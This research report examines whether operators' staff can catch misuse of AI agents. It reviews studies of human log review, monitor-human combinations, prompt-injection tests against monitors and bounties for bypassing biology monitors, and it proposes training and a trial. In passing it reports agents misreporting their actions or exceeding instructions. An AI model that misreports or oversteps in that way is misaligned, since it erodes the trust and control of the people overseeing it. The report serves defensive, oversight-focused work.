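An operator's staff will more often read a record of an agent's actions than approve them live. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested something similar with 36 people who used an agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

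People found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at least four out of five. An operator that asked reviewers to send a colleague only the cases they were unsure about would therefore miss many of their mistakes.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This suggests that someone reviewing a coding agent's log needs to understand code, and that months of using agents may not substitute for that knowledge.

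People also improved, from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. That feedback may have helped, but practice with the tasks may have too.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. People caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These numbers are very small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, so the true drop may be much smaller.

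Long records also cause trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent's record listed three items in a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the record.

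The researchers then redesigned the display to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Many had accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A fraudster's project could also look reasonable, because each step could follow sensibly from the last.

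People sometimes prevented harm without recognising it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people faced websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's browsing agent doing eight others. Supervisors avoided the trick more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Yet supervisors noticed fewer of the tricks. They avoided the tricks mainly by stopping the agent when it did something they hadn't expected.

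The participants lost nothing by stopping a recording, though, whereas an operator that stopped every odd-looking session would mostly interrupt innocent customers.

Unlike an operator's staff, someone supervising their own agent knows what they asked it to do, so they can notice when it does something else. An abuse analyst has to work out what the customer wanted, and an agent that builds a fake bank page has done exactly what the customer asked. However, the analyst isn't trying to finish a piece of software at the same time.

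### When finding harm is the whole task

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on several kinds of safety question. One set contained plans for robots. When the plans were detailed and unsafe, people identified 89.7% of them without any help. (Each answer was the most common one among three people, so one person alone might do worse.)

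That is far from 13.6%. The people judging plans knew to look for danger and saw many dangerous plans, while the testers using Claude Code had other work to do and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. An abuse analyst looks for misuse, much as the people judging plans looked for danger, but encounters it at a rate closer to what the testers faced.

People did worse with longer records in which an agent might have secretly done something harmful while carrying out an ordinary task. Shi and colleagues' participants judged about 61% of these records correctly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that drew on the same collection, reported 42%. Random guessing would get about half right. These participants were recruited online and weren't security analysts, so training might help a lot. But the results suggest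 that asking an untrained support worker to look for trouble in a log won't achieve much.

### More sessions than anyone can read

A website builder with 100,000 sessions a day would need more than 1,000 full-time staff to read them all at five minutes each. Watching live would not be any easier, because agents often act faster than people can read, and one user may run several at once. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them only when needed.

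In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line can't keep up with what agents produce, and only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Anthropic and OpenAI can afford far more reviewers than a typical operator, but even they review very little of what their own agents do. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of internal agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs go to further review.

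Staff may not be allowed to read session records. When Anthropic compared real sessions with and without its monitor, it used only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An operator that promises business customers that nobody will read their files may have to leave the first check to software. If the software flags a session, the operator's staff may see only a category and an account number unless the contract lets them open the record.

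### Do reviewers agree on what is harmful?

Even when reviewers can read everything, they may disagree about whether it is misuse. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the cases where two people would agree by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

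*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between people who sorted prompts into safe and harmful. If two reviewers each call half the prompts harmful, they will agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.55 means that they agree on 77.5% and disagree on 22.5%. The researchers chose prompts that a strong safety model had got wrong, so people would presumably agree more often on ordinary ones. However, the cases in a monitor's queue also tend to be hard to classify.

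Trained reviewers still face hard cases. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a trained annotator and six AI models sorted 2,123 conversations between people and AI companions by type of harm. Agreement between the annotator and the models was 0.59, measured by kappa. The annotator looked at the models' answers before choosing the final labels, so those labels aren't an independent test of who was right.

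More detailed rules help reviewers agree about some kinds of harm. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people and AI models the same long rulebooks and asked them whether the user in each of 392 conversations intended harm. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 three reviewers did not all agree on.

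| Type of harm | Three people | Three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |

Non-violent crime is the most relevant category for most operators because it includes hacking, and reviewers disagreed about it in almost a third of conversations. Some of this disagreement matters less because reviewers often filed a case under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, and an operator deciding whether to suspend a customer may not care which category is right. But reviewers also reacted to alarming words without checking whether the rules applied. An analyst who did that would also suspend innocent customers who use those words, such as novelists.

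Berlin and Swanda think better training would probably reduce the second mistake. But the rules change so often that they consider it too expensive to retrain every reviewer each time, whereas an AI model can read the new version immediately. Even when three models agree, though, they can all be wrong. Berlin and Swanda also both work for Cisco's AI security business, which makes this kind of software.

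Training also can't make up for a policy the company hasn't set. If the company hasn't decided whether a student may copy a bank's login page for practice, two well-trained analysts could reasonably treat the same student differently.

### How much do people rely on the monitor?

When a monitor screens every session and people judge only what it flags, they may rely too much on its advice instead of their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias: following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system hasn't flagged.

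In medicine, wrong advice from decision software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely, according to a 2017 analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). For example, doctors who would otherwise get 20% of cases wrong would get about 25% wrong with the bad advice.

Automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and were paid to get through tasks quickly. The four that didn't find it all used experts on realistic tasks. Abuse analysts are experts too, but one who has hundreds of alerts to clear before going home also has reason to hurry.

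Shi and colleagues found that people who judged robot plans with an AI model's help identified 81.2% or 84.9% of the detailed unsafe plans, depending on the kind of help, compared with 89.7% for people without it. Those with help were better at recognising safe plans, so the help may have made them less suspicious. Across all the tasks, they were also much less likely to be right when the model was wrong. It isn't clear that the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the people could explain part of these results.

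A randomised trial at Microsoft had more encouraging results, and the task was closer to an operator's work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested analysts who sort emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Analysts with help from Microsoft's AI agent found up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute as those without it. Their verdicts were also 77% more accurate by the trial's measure, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Part of the improvement came from how the agent ordered the emails.

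Bono also found that analysts didn't just accept the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious. That is reassuring for innocent senders, but for catching misuse, it would be more dangerous if analysts just accepted a verdict that something is harmless. Microsoft sells the agent, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Do people add anything to a monitor?

*ADR* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents inside a company. Security analysts judged its alerts and found that 34% were real problems, most often exposed passwords or keys. Another 17% were real but not malicious, and many of these came from the company's own staff testing its security. The other 49% were false alarms, often caused by long sessions with a lot of code.

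A website builder looking for rare fraudsters should expect a precision well below 34%, because exposed passwords are fairly common inside a company. The results also exclude attacks the monitor never flagged.

Analysts also misjudge some of the flags they review. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that experienced security analysts typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. At those rates, in the invented queue of 1,008 flags described earlier, they would catch about seven of the eight real cases but wrongly confirm between 200 and 300 harmless ones. The AI agent in the same paper recognised 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, so it would wrongly confirm about as many harmless cases. The comparison is rough because the analysts' figures come from everyday operations and the agent's from a test.

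If people and monitors make different mistakes, combining them should help. The results so far are disappointing:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 89.0% | 89.6% if either could block |
| Safety questions answered correctly (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 65.3% | No average gain over the better of the two |
| Mixed questions answered correctly (Xu and colleagues) | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

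Anthropic's monitor missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%). They stopped 137 of the 937 that the monitor caught (15%). The testers therefore added little to the monitor, perhaps because the commands it missed also looked more innocent to people.

In Shi and colleagues' study, participants were right and the AI model was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have given 78.0% accuracy. But nobody had a reliable way to tell when to believe the participants, and the model was often confident when it was wrong.

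Fact-checking has produced a better result. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI model working alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the cases in which the model was least confident. People got 71.3% of those cases right, compared with 60.5% for the model. An operator could copy this by sending analysts the sessions in which its monitor is least confident, provided that the monitor's confidence predicts its mistakes and the analysts are better at judging those sessions.

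Monitors also do well against planted instructions, though their effect can be hard to measure. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attacks, each tried ten times. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded without a monitor and 5.8% with one. Against Anthropic's models, only 0.09% succeeded without Anthropic's own monitor and none with it, so the monitor had little room to improve the result.

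Some businesses have already moved people away from routine decisions. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for hijacked business accounts. It reviews an account in about three minutes and usually decides without a person. People still label cases and evaluate the system, but they review live decisions only for some managed accounts, where wrongly acting against a real business would do the most damage. These reviews are mainly meant to protect innocent customers from the system's mistakes, not to find hijacked accounts it missed.

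## What kind of training would be worth giving operators?

If a monitor does most of the checking, an operator's staff mainly need to know how to handle what reaches them, such as a complaint, a spending alert or a flagged session. Nobody appears to have tested a course for that work, so any design for one is inferred from training that has succeeded elsewhere and could be wrong.

### Conditions that seem to matter

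Training has worked best when people learned a specific sign and a set response to it, found out quickly whether they were right, practised regularly, and had the authority to pause whatever worried them. Few programmes met all five conditions. Baggage screeners had a clear target, instant feedback and weekly practice, and the tellers who took the BankSafe course had familiar patterns to look for and could often hold the money. Because programmes combined several conditions, it's hard to say how much each one contributed. Feedback and practice probably aren't enough by themselves, since office workers got some of both in the phishing trials and improved very little.

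A short course could teach operators to spot fake login pages and stolen keys, which can leave specific signs. It should probably leave romance scams and questions about viruses to specialists, because these usually lack such signs.

Writing down a set response takes almost no effort. In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser compares "be careful with AI" to the old advice to be suspicious of links, which people couldn't follow because they needed links to do their jobs. Zeltser would instead "teach when to escalate, not what to fear". The essay is about employees whose own AI tools mislead them, but the advice would also suit a support worker who thinks a website looks odd and doesn't know whom to tell. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to document who responds to an incident, how to stop the agent and what has to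 happen before it can resume, and to rehearse this before giving an agent much freedom.

Operators will find quick feedback the hardest condition to meet, because an analyst who clears a fraudster may never learn of the mistake. The obvious remedy is to plant test cases. The company could also send a single email telling whoever raised a suspicion how the case ended.

Regular practice takes little staff time if only a few people need much of it. If ten abuse analysts spent 20 minutes a week on test sessions, as the baggage screeners did on X-ray images, they would use about 160 hours a year in total. An invented complaint every month or so could be enough for support workers.

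Employees need the authority to act before they get the training, since even a well-trained junior employee won't shut down every agent on a hunch. A website-building company, for example, would first need to give its staff an easily reversible way to pause one customer or take one site offline. Its managers would also have to promise that nobody will get into trouble for a reasonable pause that turns out to be a mistake.

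### What each group would learn

Support staff would learn which complaints to pass on. The most valuable ones often come from people who aren't customers, such as someone who has typed a password into a fake bank page, or a bank's fraud team that has found such a page. These complaints are easy to lose because a support worker may start by looking up the person's account, and non-customers don't have one. Staff would also pass on complaints from customers whose agent did something they hadn't asked for, since planted instructions could be the cause.

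The support worker would send every such complaint to the same abuse analyst or shared inbox, with the site's address, a screenshot and the time of the visit. The worker wouldn't have to decide whether the site was fraudulent.

Engineers would rehearse replacing an access key without breaking the product, because someone who has never done it may hesitate when a thief is using the key. They would also learn that stopping an agent and removing its access are separate steps. OpenAI explains that a token the agent already has may keep working after the agent stops, and that cancelling a token doesn't end a task already under way.

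OpenAI already tells operators what to do when its monitor stops a conversation because the agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. They should send no further actions, keep the records, and have the person responsible for the task compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. They also shouldn't retry the task automatically, which is worth practising because many engineers will rerun a failed request without thinking. Operators could follow the same steps if they noticed unusual tool calls, such as an agent searching for passwords or sending files to a new address.

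Abuse analysts need the most training because they have to judge what a customer is doing. They would practise on recorded sessions and see the right answer after each. Some sessions would show misuse, and others would show innocent activity that resembles it, such as a student's copy of a bank page or an authorised security test. The recordings should cover several kinds of misuse, since practice with one kind may not help people find another, and the company should replace the recordings often.

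Analysts would also learn to check a customer's story with someone other than the customer, and to choose a proportionate response. An analyst who has asked about heavy use may only need to slow the account while waiting for an answer, but a live phishing page needs to come down at once.

### From a spending alert to a paused account

Suppose a website builder that uses OpenAI's models has a separate project for requests from free-trial customers, which normally cost $200 a day. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls on monthly spending, an alert that only sends a notification and a hard limit that makes further requests fail. The company has set an alert at $3,000 and expects it around the 15th of each month, but this month it arrives at 10:40 on the 9th.

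1. The engineer on duty compares the lab's usage log with the company's own records. Every request matches a customer's project, so a stolen key is unlikely. If some requests hadn't matched, the engineer would have replaced the key and cancelled the old one.
2. The engineer sorts the spending by customer. Most of the extra $1,400 comes from an account that someone opened the day before, whose agent has built 200 nearly identical sites. At 10:55 the engineer sends the account number to an abuse analyst, without trying to work out what the sites are for.
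3. The analyst opens three of the sites and finds the same bank's login page at three unrelated addresses. The support inbox has a complaint from a woman who typed her password into one of them that morning.
4. Under the company's rules, a page with a bank's logo stays offline until the customer proves that they work for the bank. At 11:10 the analyst pauses the account, stops the sessions that are still running and takes down all 200 sites.
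5. The analyst asks the customer for proof and phones the bank, which has never heard of them. The pause becomes a ban.
6. The analyst sends the lab a report with the customer's safety identifier, the times and ID numbers of a few requests, and a description of what the agent built. The customer's name isn't needed.

Half an hour passed between the alert and the pause. Both employees had to know what to do next and have permission to do it, but neither had to be unusually perceptive. The alert helped only because the fraudster built so many sites. Five sites would have added about $35 to the bill, and the woman's complaint might then have been the only sign.

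Staff also need to know where to report misuse. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* gives an email address for safety issues. OpenAI directs developers who notice a safety or security issue to its vulnerability disclosure programme, which sounds more suited to reporting software flaws than dishonest customers. The company should ask the lab in advance and put the answer in the course.

If the website builder uses models from several labs, it may need to warn more than one of them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes an operator's code for a customer to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whichever handles the request. The analyst could then give the same code to every lab whose models the fraudster had used.

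### Would safer defaults do more?

An operator could spend the money on safer defaults instead, such as spending caps, narrow permissions and checks on who its customers are. These work at all hours and don't depend on staff staying alert. A hard spending limit takes a few minutes to set up. A limit of $500 a month, if it had taken effect promptly, would have prevented most of the $82,314 bill that the thief ran up for the firm in Mexico.

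OpenAI's project budgets once sent alerts but didn't stop requests, according to a post in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. OpenAI now offers hard limits, but operators have to turn them on, and spending can go slightly over because the limits take a little while to work.

Narrow permissions can prevent harm that trained staff would probably miss. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of a company whose purchasing agent has broad access to its email, contracts and finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent approved the payments, so training staff to read logs might not help. If the agent hadn't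 been allowed to approve payments, the attacker couldn't have used it to approve them.

Anthropic relies heavily on such controls when it relaxes its limits on hacking-related work for approved security professionals. Its *Cyber Verification Program* requires applicants to prove who they are and organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the basic tier won't allow long-lived keys. Under a seven-day rule, the criminals who used a stolen key for three weeks would have lost access within a week unless they had stolen another. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products into the program if customers can give the model their own prompts, however well the operator has trained its staff.

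But defaults still leave decisions to people. In the website builder's case, a hard limit would eventually have stopped the fraudster's requests, but it would also have stopped every other free-trial customer's and left 200 phishing sites online. An engineer would then have had to decide whether to raise the limit. With honest customers complaining, an engineer without training might well have raised it before checking who had used it up.

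Operators face the same kind of decision with permission checks. OpenAI advises operators whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to pause ambiguous ones for human approval, and to keep them blocked if review isn't available. An operator with no reviewer at night would stay safe, but its honest customers would have to wait until morning. OpenAI also advises companies that use agents to limit automatic responses to well-defined steps approved in advance, and to leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people.

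Some misuse also gets past the defaults. A fake bank page costs a few dollars to build and needs no unusual permissions, so spending caps and narrow permissions do little to prevent it. Checking customers' identities should deter some fraudsters, but others will use stolen documents or pay someone to open an account for them.

Operators should probably pay for safer defaults first, then train people to handle what those defaults stop or flag. A three-person startup might need only a spending limit, keys that expire, a customer login and a page of emergency instructions. A large website builder would have enough alerts to justify weekly practice for its analysts.

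### Existing courses and guidance

The nearest thing to a standard for this training is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. To meet it, a company must include AI security in its staff training, tailor the training to each person's role, and test its plan for handling incidents. But the standard is mostly about attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with the data a model learns from, so a company could probably meet it with a course that never mentioned customers who build phishing pages. It also sets no measure of whether the training works.

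Industry groups have published advice for smaller businesses. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026) is a guide to using agents without increasing the risk of cyberattacks and data leaks. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends limiting what an agent can access, testing it before use and keeping people involved. Both are mainly for businesses that use agents in their own work, where the danger is that the agent might harm the business. Operators also have to worry about customers misusing the agent.

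Software companies offer some teaching too. Salesforce's *Promote responsible and ethical agents*, a lesson for people who set up agents, recommends strict access controls, alerts and regular audits. Anthropic mostly gives operators articles to read. The *Safeguards* section of its help site lists 18, including advice on safety tools and on serving minors, but none appears from its title to be a course for an operator's staff.

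None of these organisations appears to have measured whether its guidance helps staff catch more misuse.

### A trial that could settle the matter

Microsoft's trial of an AI assistant for security analysts is a useful model. Bono randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups, and each analyst sorted 25 emails that experts had already classified. One group had no AI help, another saw the AI agent's verdicts, and the third got the emails in the order the agent had chosen, without knowing that an AI was involved. This design could separate the benefit of a better order from that of the agent's verdicts.

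A trial of training could also use three groups. One would take the full course, one would get only a monthly reminder to report anything suspicious, and one would get neither until the trial was over. If the reminder worked as well as the course, operators could skip the course and save the money. Researchers would assign whole teams at random, because people who took the course would tell their teammates what they had learned.

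For three months, the researchers would plant harmless test cases in each team's ordinary work. Support staff might get an invented complaint, engineers a usage log with requests that match no customer, and analysts a recorded session in which an agent builds a phishing page. A recording would be safer because asking a live agent to build such a page could lead the lab to suspend the operator. The researchers would also plant innocent cases that look like misuse, so that a team couldn't score well by flagging everything.

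The trial would have three outcomes:

- **Hit rate:** measured on the planted misuse.
- **False alarm rate:** measured on the look-alikes and on a random sample of real sessions that experts had judged harmless.
- **Time to stop:** the time from the first visible sign to the pause.

The researchers should compare the share of all planted cases that each group stopped within an hour. The average time taken to stop a case could mislead them because it leaves out the cases staff missed. If the course helped staff catch difficult cases that took longer to recognise, that average would rise even though the staff had improved.

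Suppose untrained staff catch 30% of the planted cases and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 45%. The number of planted cases needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.30 and p₂ is 0.45, which gives about 160. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless course would have a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the course raised the hit rate to 45%, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

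That calculation treats every planted case as independent, but cases given to the same team aren't. A well-managed team may catch most of its cases, while an overworked one misses nearly all. To correct for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of planted cases per team and ρ measures how similar results are within a team. With 20 cases per team and a ρ of 0.05, which is only a guess, the trial needs almost twice as many cases.

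| Rise in hit rate to detect | Planted cases per group if independent | Planted cases per group with clustering | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 45% | 160 | 312 | 16 |
| 30% to 40% | 354 | About 690 | 35 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,374 | About 2,680 | 134 |

A trial large enough to detect a benefit as small as those in the phishing trials would be very expensive. But a course that raised the hit rate by only five percentage points might not be worth weekly practice, so a trial designed to detect a 15-point rise would still help an operator decide whether to use the course.

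The false alarm rate needs a separate sample size calculation. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would take about 1,060 harmless cases per group, before allowing for clustering. A large operator has plenty of harmless sessions, but experts would have to confirm that they were harmless. At five minutes per session, the review would take about 88 hours per group.

The planted cases might also improve the performance of all the teams, even the untrained ones. The trial would then measure what the course adds to regular testing, and an operator that bought the course without the tests might get a different result.

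The trial would need three groups of 16 teams, or 48 teams in all. With three people per team, that is 144 people, nearly all of the 146 who worked at Lovable in early 2026. Several operators would therefore have to join the trial, and a lab could recruit them from among its customers.

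## How far should labs' safeguards rely on operators?

Until someone runs a trial like that, labs have to decide how much to rely on operators without knowing how much misuse operators catch. A lab that relies on them too much could let harmful requests through, expecting operators to stop them. But operators know their own customers, and labs could waste that knowledge by ignoring them.

### Three ways to divide the work

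A lab could plan as if operators catch nothing, making its own safeguards strong enough to be acceptable alone and treating anything an operator catches as a bonus. *Deviant Machines* (2026) comes close to this view. It assigns the duty to prevent harm according to each party's control, resources, role and ability to foresee the harm, and concludes that the developer has the main duty in most cases. But the paper is about misbehaving AI systems, so its argument only partly applies to dishonest customers. A lab controls how its model responds to a fraudster, but not who opens an account with an operator such as a website builder.

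Operators could instead have the main duty, because they know their customers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. The model only recommends an action, and the agent software around it then decides whether to accept the recommendation and use the tools. The paper therefore gives that software "the ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm", and to fix any problems involving other people. Software can't compensate anyone, so this duty would probably fall on the operator that runs it.

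That argument shows the operator is well placed to stop an action, but not that it can recognise a harmful one. A website builder can block any page, but it first has to work out which are fake.

The duties could also depend on the type of harm. The lab would be almost entirely responsible for preventing help with a biological weapon, and the operator would take on more responsibility for preventing phishing pages. Anthropic already treats biology as a special case. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it accepts that its monitors will send some honest researchers' requests to a less capable model, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Few people would accept the same trade-off for login pages, which honest designers build all the time.

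Operators' knowledge is most useful against fraud such as the dating apps with invented people, which no single conversation revealed. In hacking and biology, labs usually have more evidence to work from.

Operators differ much more than labs do in their ability to spot misuse. If a rule made every operator mainly responsible for spotting it, some companies would have nobody to do the work.

Labs can act faster than operators before the harm begins, because their monitors can block an answer before the customer sees it. Once a phishing page is online, a lab can only refuse further requests, but the operator can take the page down.

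### What does an operator gain by acting?

Flagging a customer can cost an operator a subscription, while the people that customer harms are usually strangers. Suppose a website builder loses C if it bans an honest customer and D if it leaves a fraudster alone. If p is the chance that a customer is a fraudster, a ban makes financial sense when

p > C / (C + D)

If banning an honest customer loses the company $600 in fees (C) and missing a fraudster costs it $100 in complaints and staff time (D), it should ban a customer only when it is at least 86% sure that the customer is a fraudster. If the law made the company repay victims, as British banks must, and D rose to $5,400, it should ban a customer once it is 10% sure, even though nine out of ten customers at that threshold would be honest.

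A pause that staff can easily reverse makes this conflict much less severe. If pausing an honest customer costs only $20, the company has reason to act at 17%, even without a new law.

Labs can also give operators a reason to prevent misuse by threatening to cut off their access to the model. But the threat works only for misuse the lab notices, and too severe a threat could backfire, as high fines do in Takáts's model of banks.

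Labs have a similar conflict of interest. A large operator may pay a lab millions of dollars a year, so suspending that operator could cost the lab far more than a website builder loses by banning one customer. Giving labs the main duty therefore doesn't remove the problem of lost revenue.

### Who pays when an operator misses misuse?

Fraudsters are liable for their frauds, but victims often can't find them and may look for a company to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites two cases from 2024 that could help victims do this. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed on the claim that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. Neither case involved a dishonest customer, and the California court hadn't yet decided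 whether Workday was liable.

According to the same paper, businesses that use AI agents ought to know that agents can exceed their instructions, because so many incidents have been published. A victim's lawyer could make the same argument about phishing on website builders, which has been in the news since 2025.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will treat an agent as an instrument of the business that deploys it. Being able to configure, restrict and shut down the agent would probably count as control. That treatment would help someone whose order an agent got wrong. It would be less helpful to the victim of a fake bank page, because the agent was also the fraudster's instrument.

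European law gives victims little extra help against operators. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the AI Act deals only indirectly with misuse by deployers' customers and doesn't require deployers to anticipate new malicious uses, such as someone hijacking an agent. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims.

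Another European law, the Digital Services Act, protects companies that host other people's content. A host generally isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. It's less clear whether this covers a page that the host's own agent wrote. A host also doesn't lose its protection just by looking for illegal content in good faith. But a company that trains its staff to find phishing pages will learn about more of them and then have to remove them or risk being liable, so a careless company might prefer not to look.

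Legal scholars have proposed several ways to make companies pay more often, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two. Under product liability, a company that develops an AI application could have to pay for harm caused by a defective design. Under the doctrine of unjust enrichment, a court could make the company give up profits it had earned unfairly at others' expense. For a website builder, those profits might include fees from fraudsters. According to the paper, there is no established legal doctrine for failures of autonomous agents.

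A company could respond that the customer's malicious request was the real cause. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that such a request can be a superseding cause, an event that relieves earlier parties of liability. But it argues that a developer might still be partly liable if it was negligent in making a tool so easy to exploit.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes requiring whichever company controls the logging, the developer or the deployer, to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls and approvals. This rule would be particularly useful under zero data retention. The records would also let a court see whether the operator had ignored a warning.

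### The credit Anthropic gives operators

Anthropic regularly reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) discusses chemical and biological weapons at length, and the public version doesn't count ordinary operators' monitoring as a safeguard. Anthropic relies on monitors that block dangerous requests and answers in real time. It also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for new ways to get past these monitors on a wide range of questions, and hires companies to search criminal forums for such methods and for stolen keys. For public safety reasons, Anthropic withheld one section on safeguards, so the full version may contain more.

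Anthropic regularly sends the same test prompts through its own service and Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that all three block the same content. It also recommends that, across the industry, the developer be responsible for making "a strong argument" that its products won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic makes that argument without claiming that operators will notice misuse, so it gives no evidence that they would.

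Anthropic relies on outside organisations when it turns off its monitors for them, which it does because some researchers need answers that the monitors would block. In February, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Some users with American security clearances could also use the models without these monitors. In 2025, Anthropic described checking whether an organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security. None of these checks measures whether the organisation's staff would notice a colleague misusing the model.

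Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees of large organisations instead of everyone there. It also monitors how exempt customers use its models and looks for their stolen keys. It considers abuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible", but its public report gives no figure for how often the customers themselves catch misuse.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement for hacking. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker hacking safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, after incidents in outside organisations' systems.

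A mistake at Anthropic shows how weak other companies' checks can be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off the biology monitors for contractors who rated Claude's answers and stopped the monitors' flags from reaching any reviewer. About 50,000 people had this access from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

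Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. Of the 1,197 conversations the model flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the testers' conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This doesn't show that the vendors' vetting worked. Perhaps none of the 50,000 contractors wanted to build a weapon, or the search missed someone who did. Contractors also aren't an operator's customers. But for eleven months that vetting was one of the few protections left, and Anthropic didn't know how little the vetting could do. Anthropic has since raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low".

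### When two layers miss the same cases

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse agents that run on one lab's model. The lab catches 90% of the attempts and operators catch 30%. If their failures are independent, operators catch 30 of the 100 attempts the lab misses, so 70 get through. If operators catch only what the lab has already caught, all 100 get through.

Now suppose the lab relaxes its safeguards until it catches only 80%, because it is counting on operators and perhaps wants to block fewer honest customers.

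| Lab's hit rate | Misuse that gets through if failures are independent | Misuse that gets through if operators catch only what the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 10% |
| 80% | 14% | 20% |

Even if the lab and operators fail independently, the lab lets through twice as much misuse after relaxing its safeguards. To make up for this, operators would have to catch 65% of the misuse that gets past the lab, up from 30%. They would have to catch 50% just to match what the lab achieved alone when it caught 90%.

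In general, the share of misuse that gets through is

(1 − a)(1 − r)

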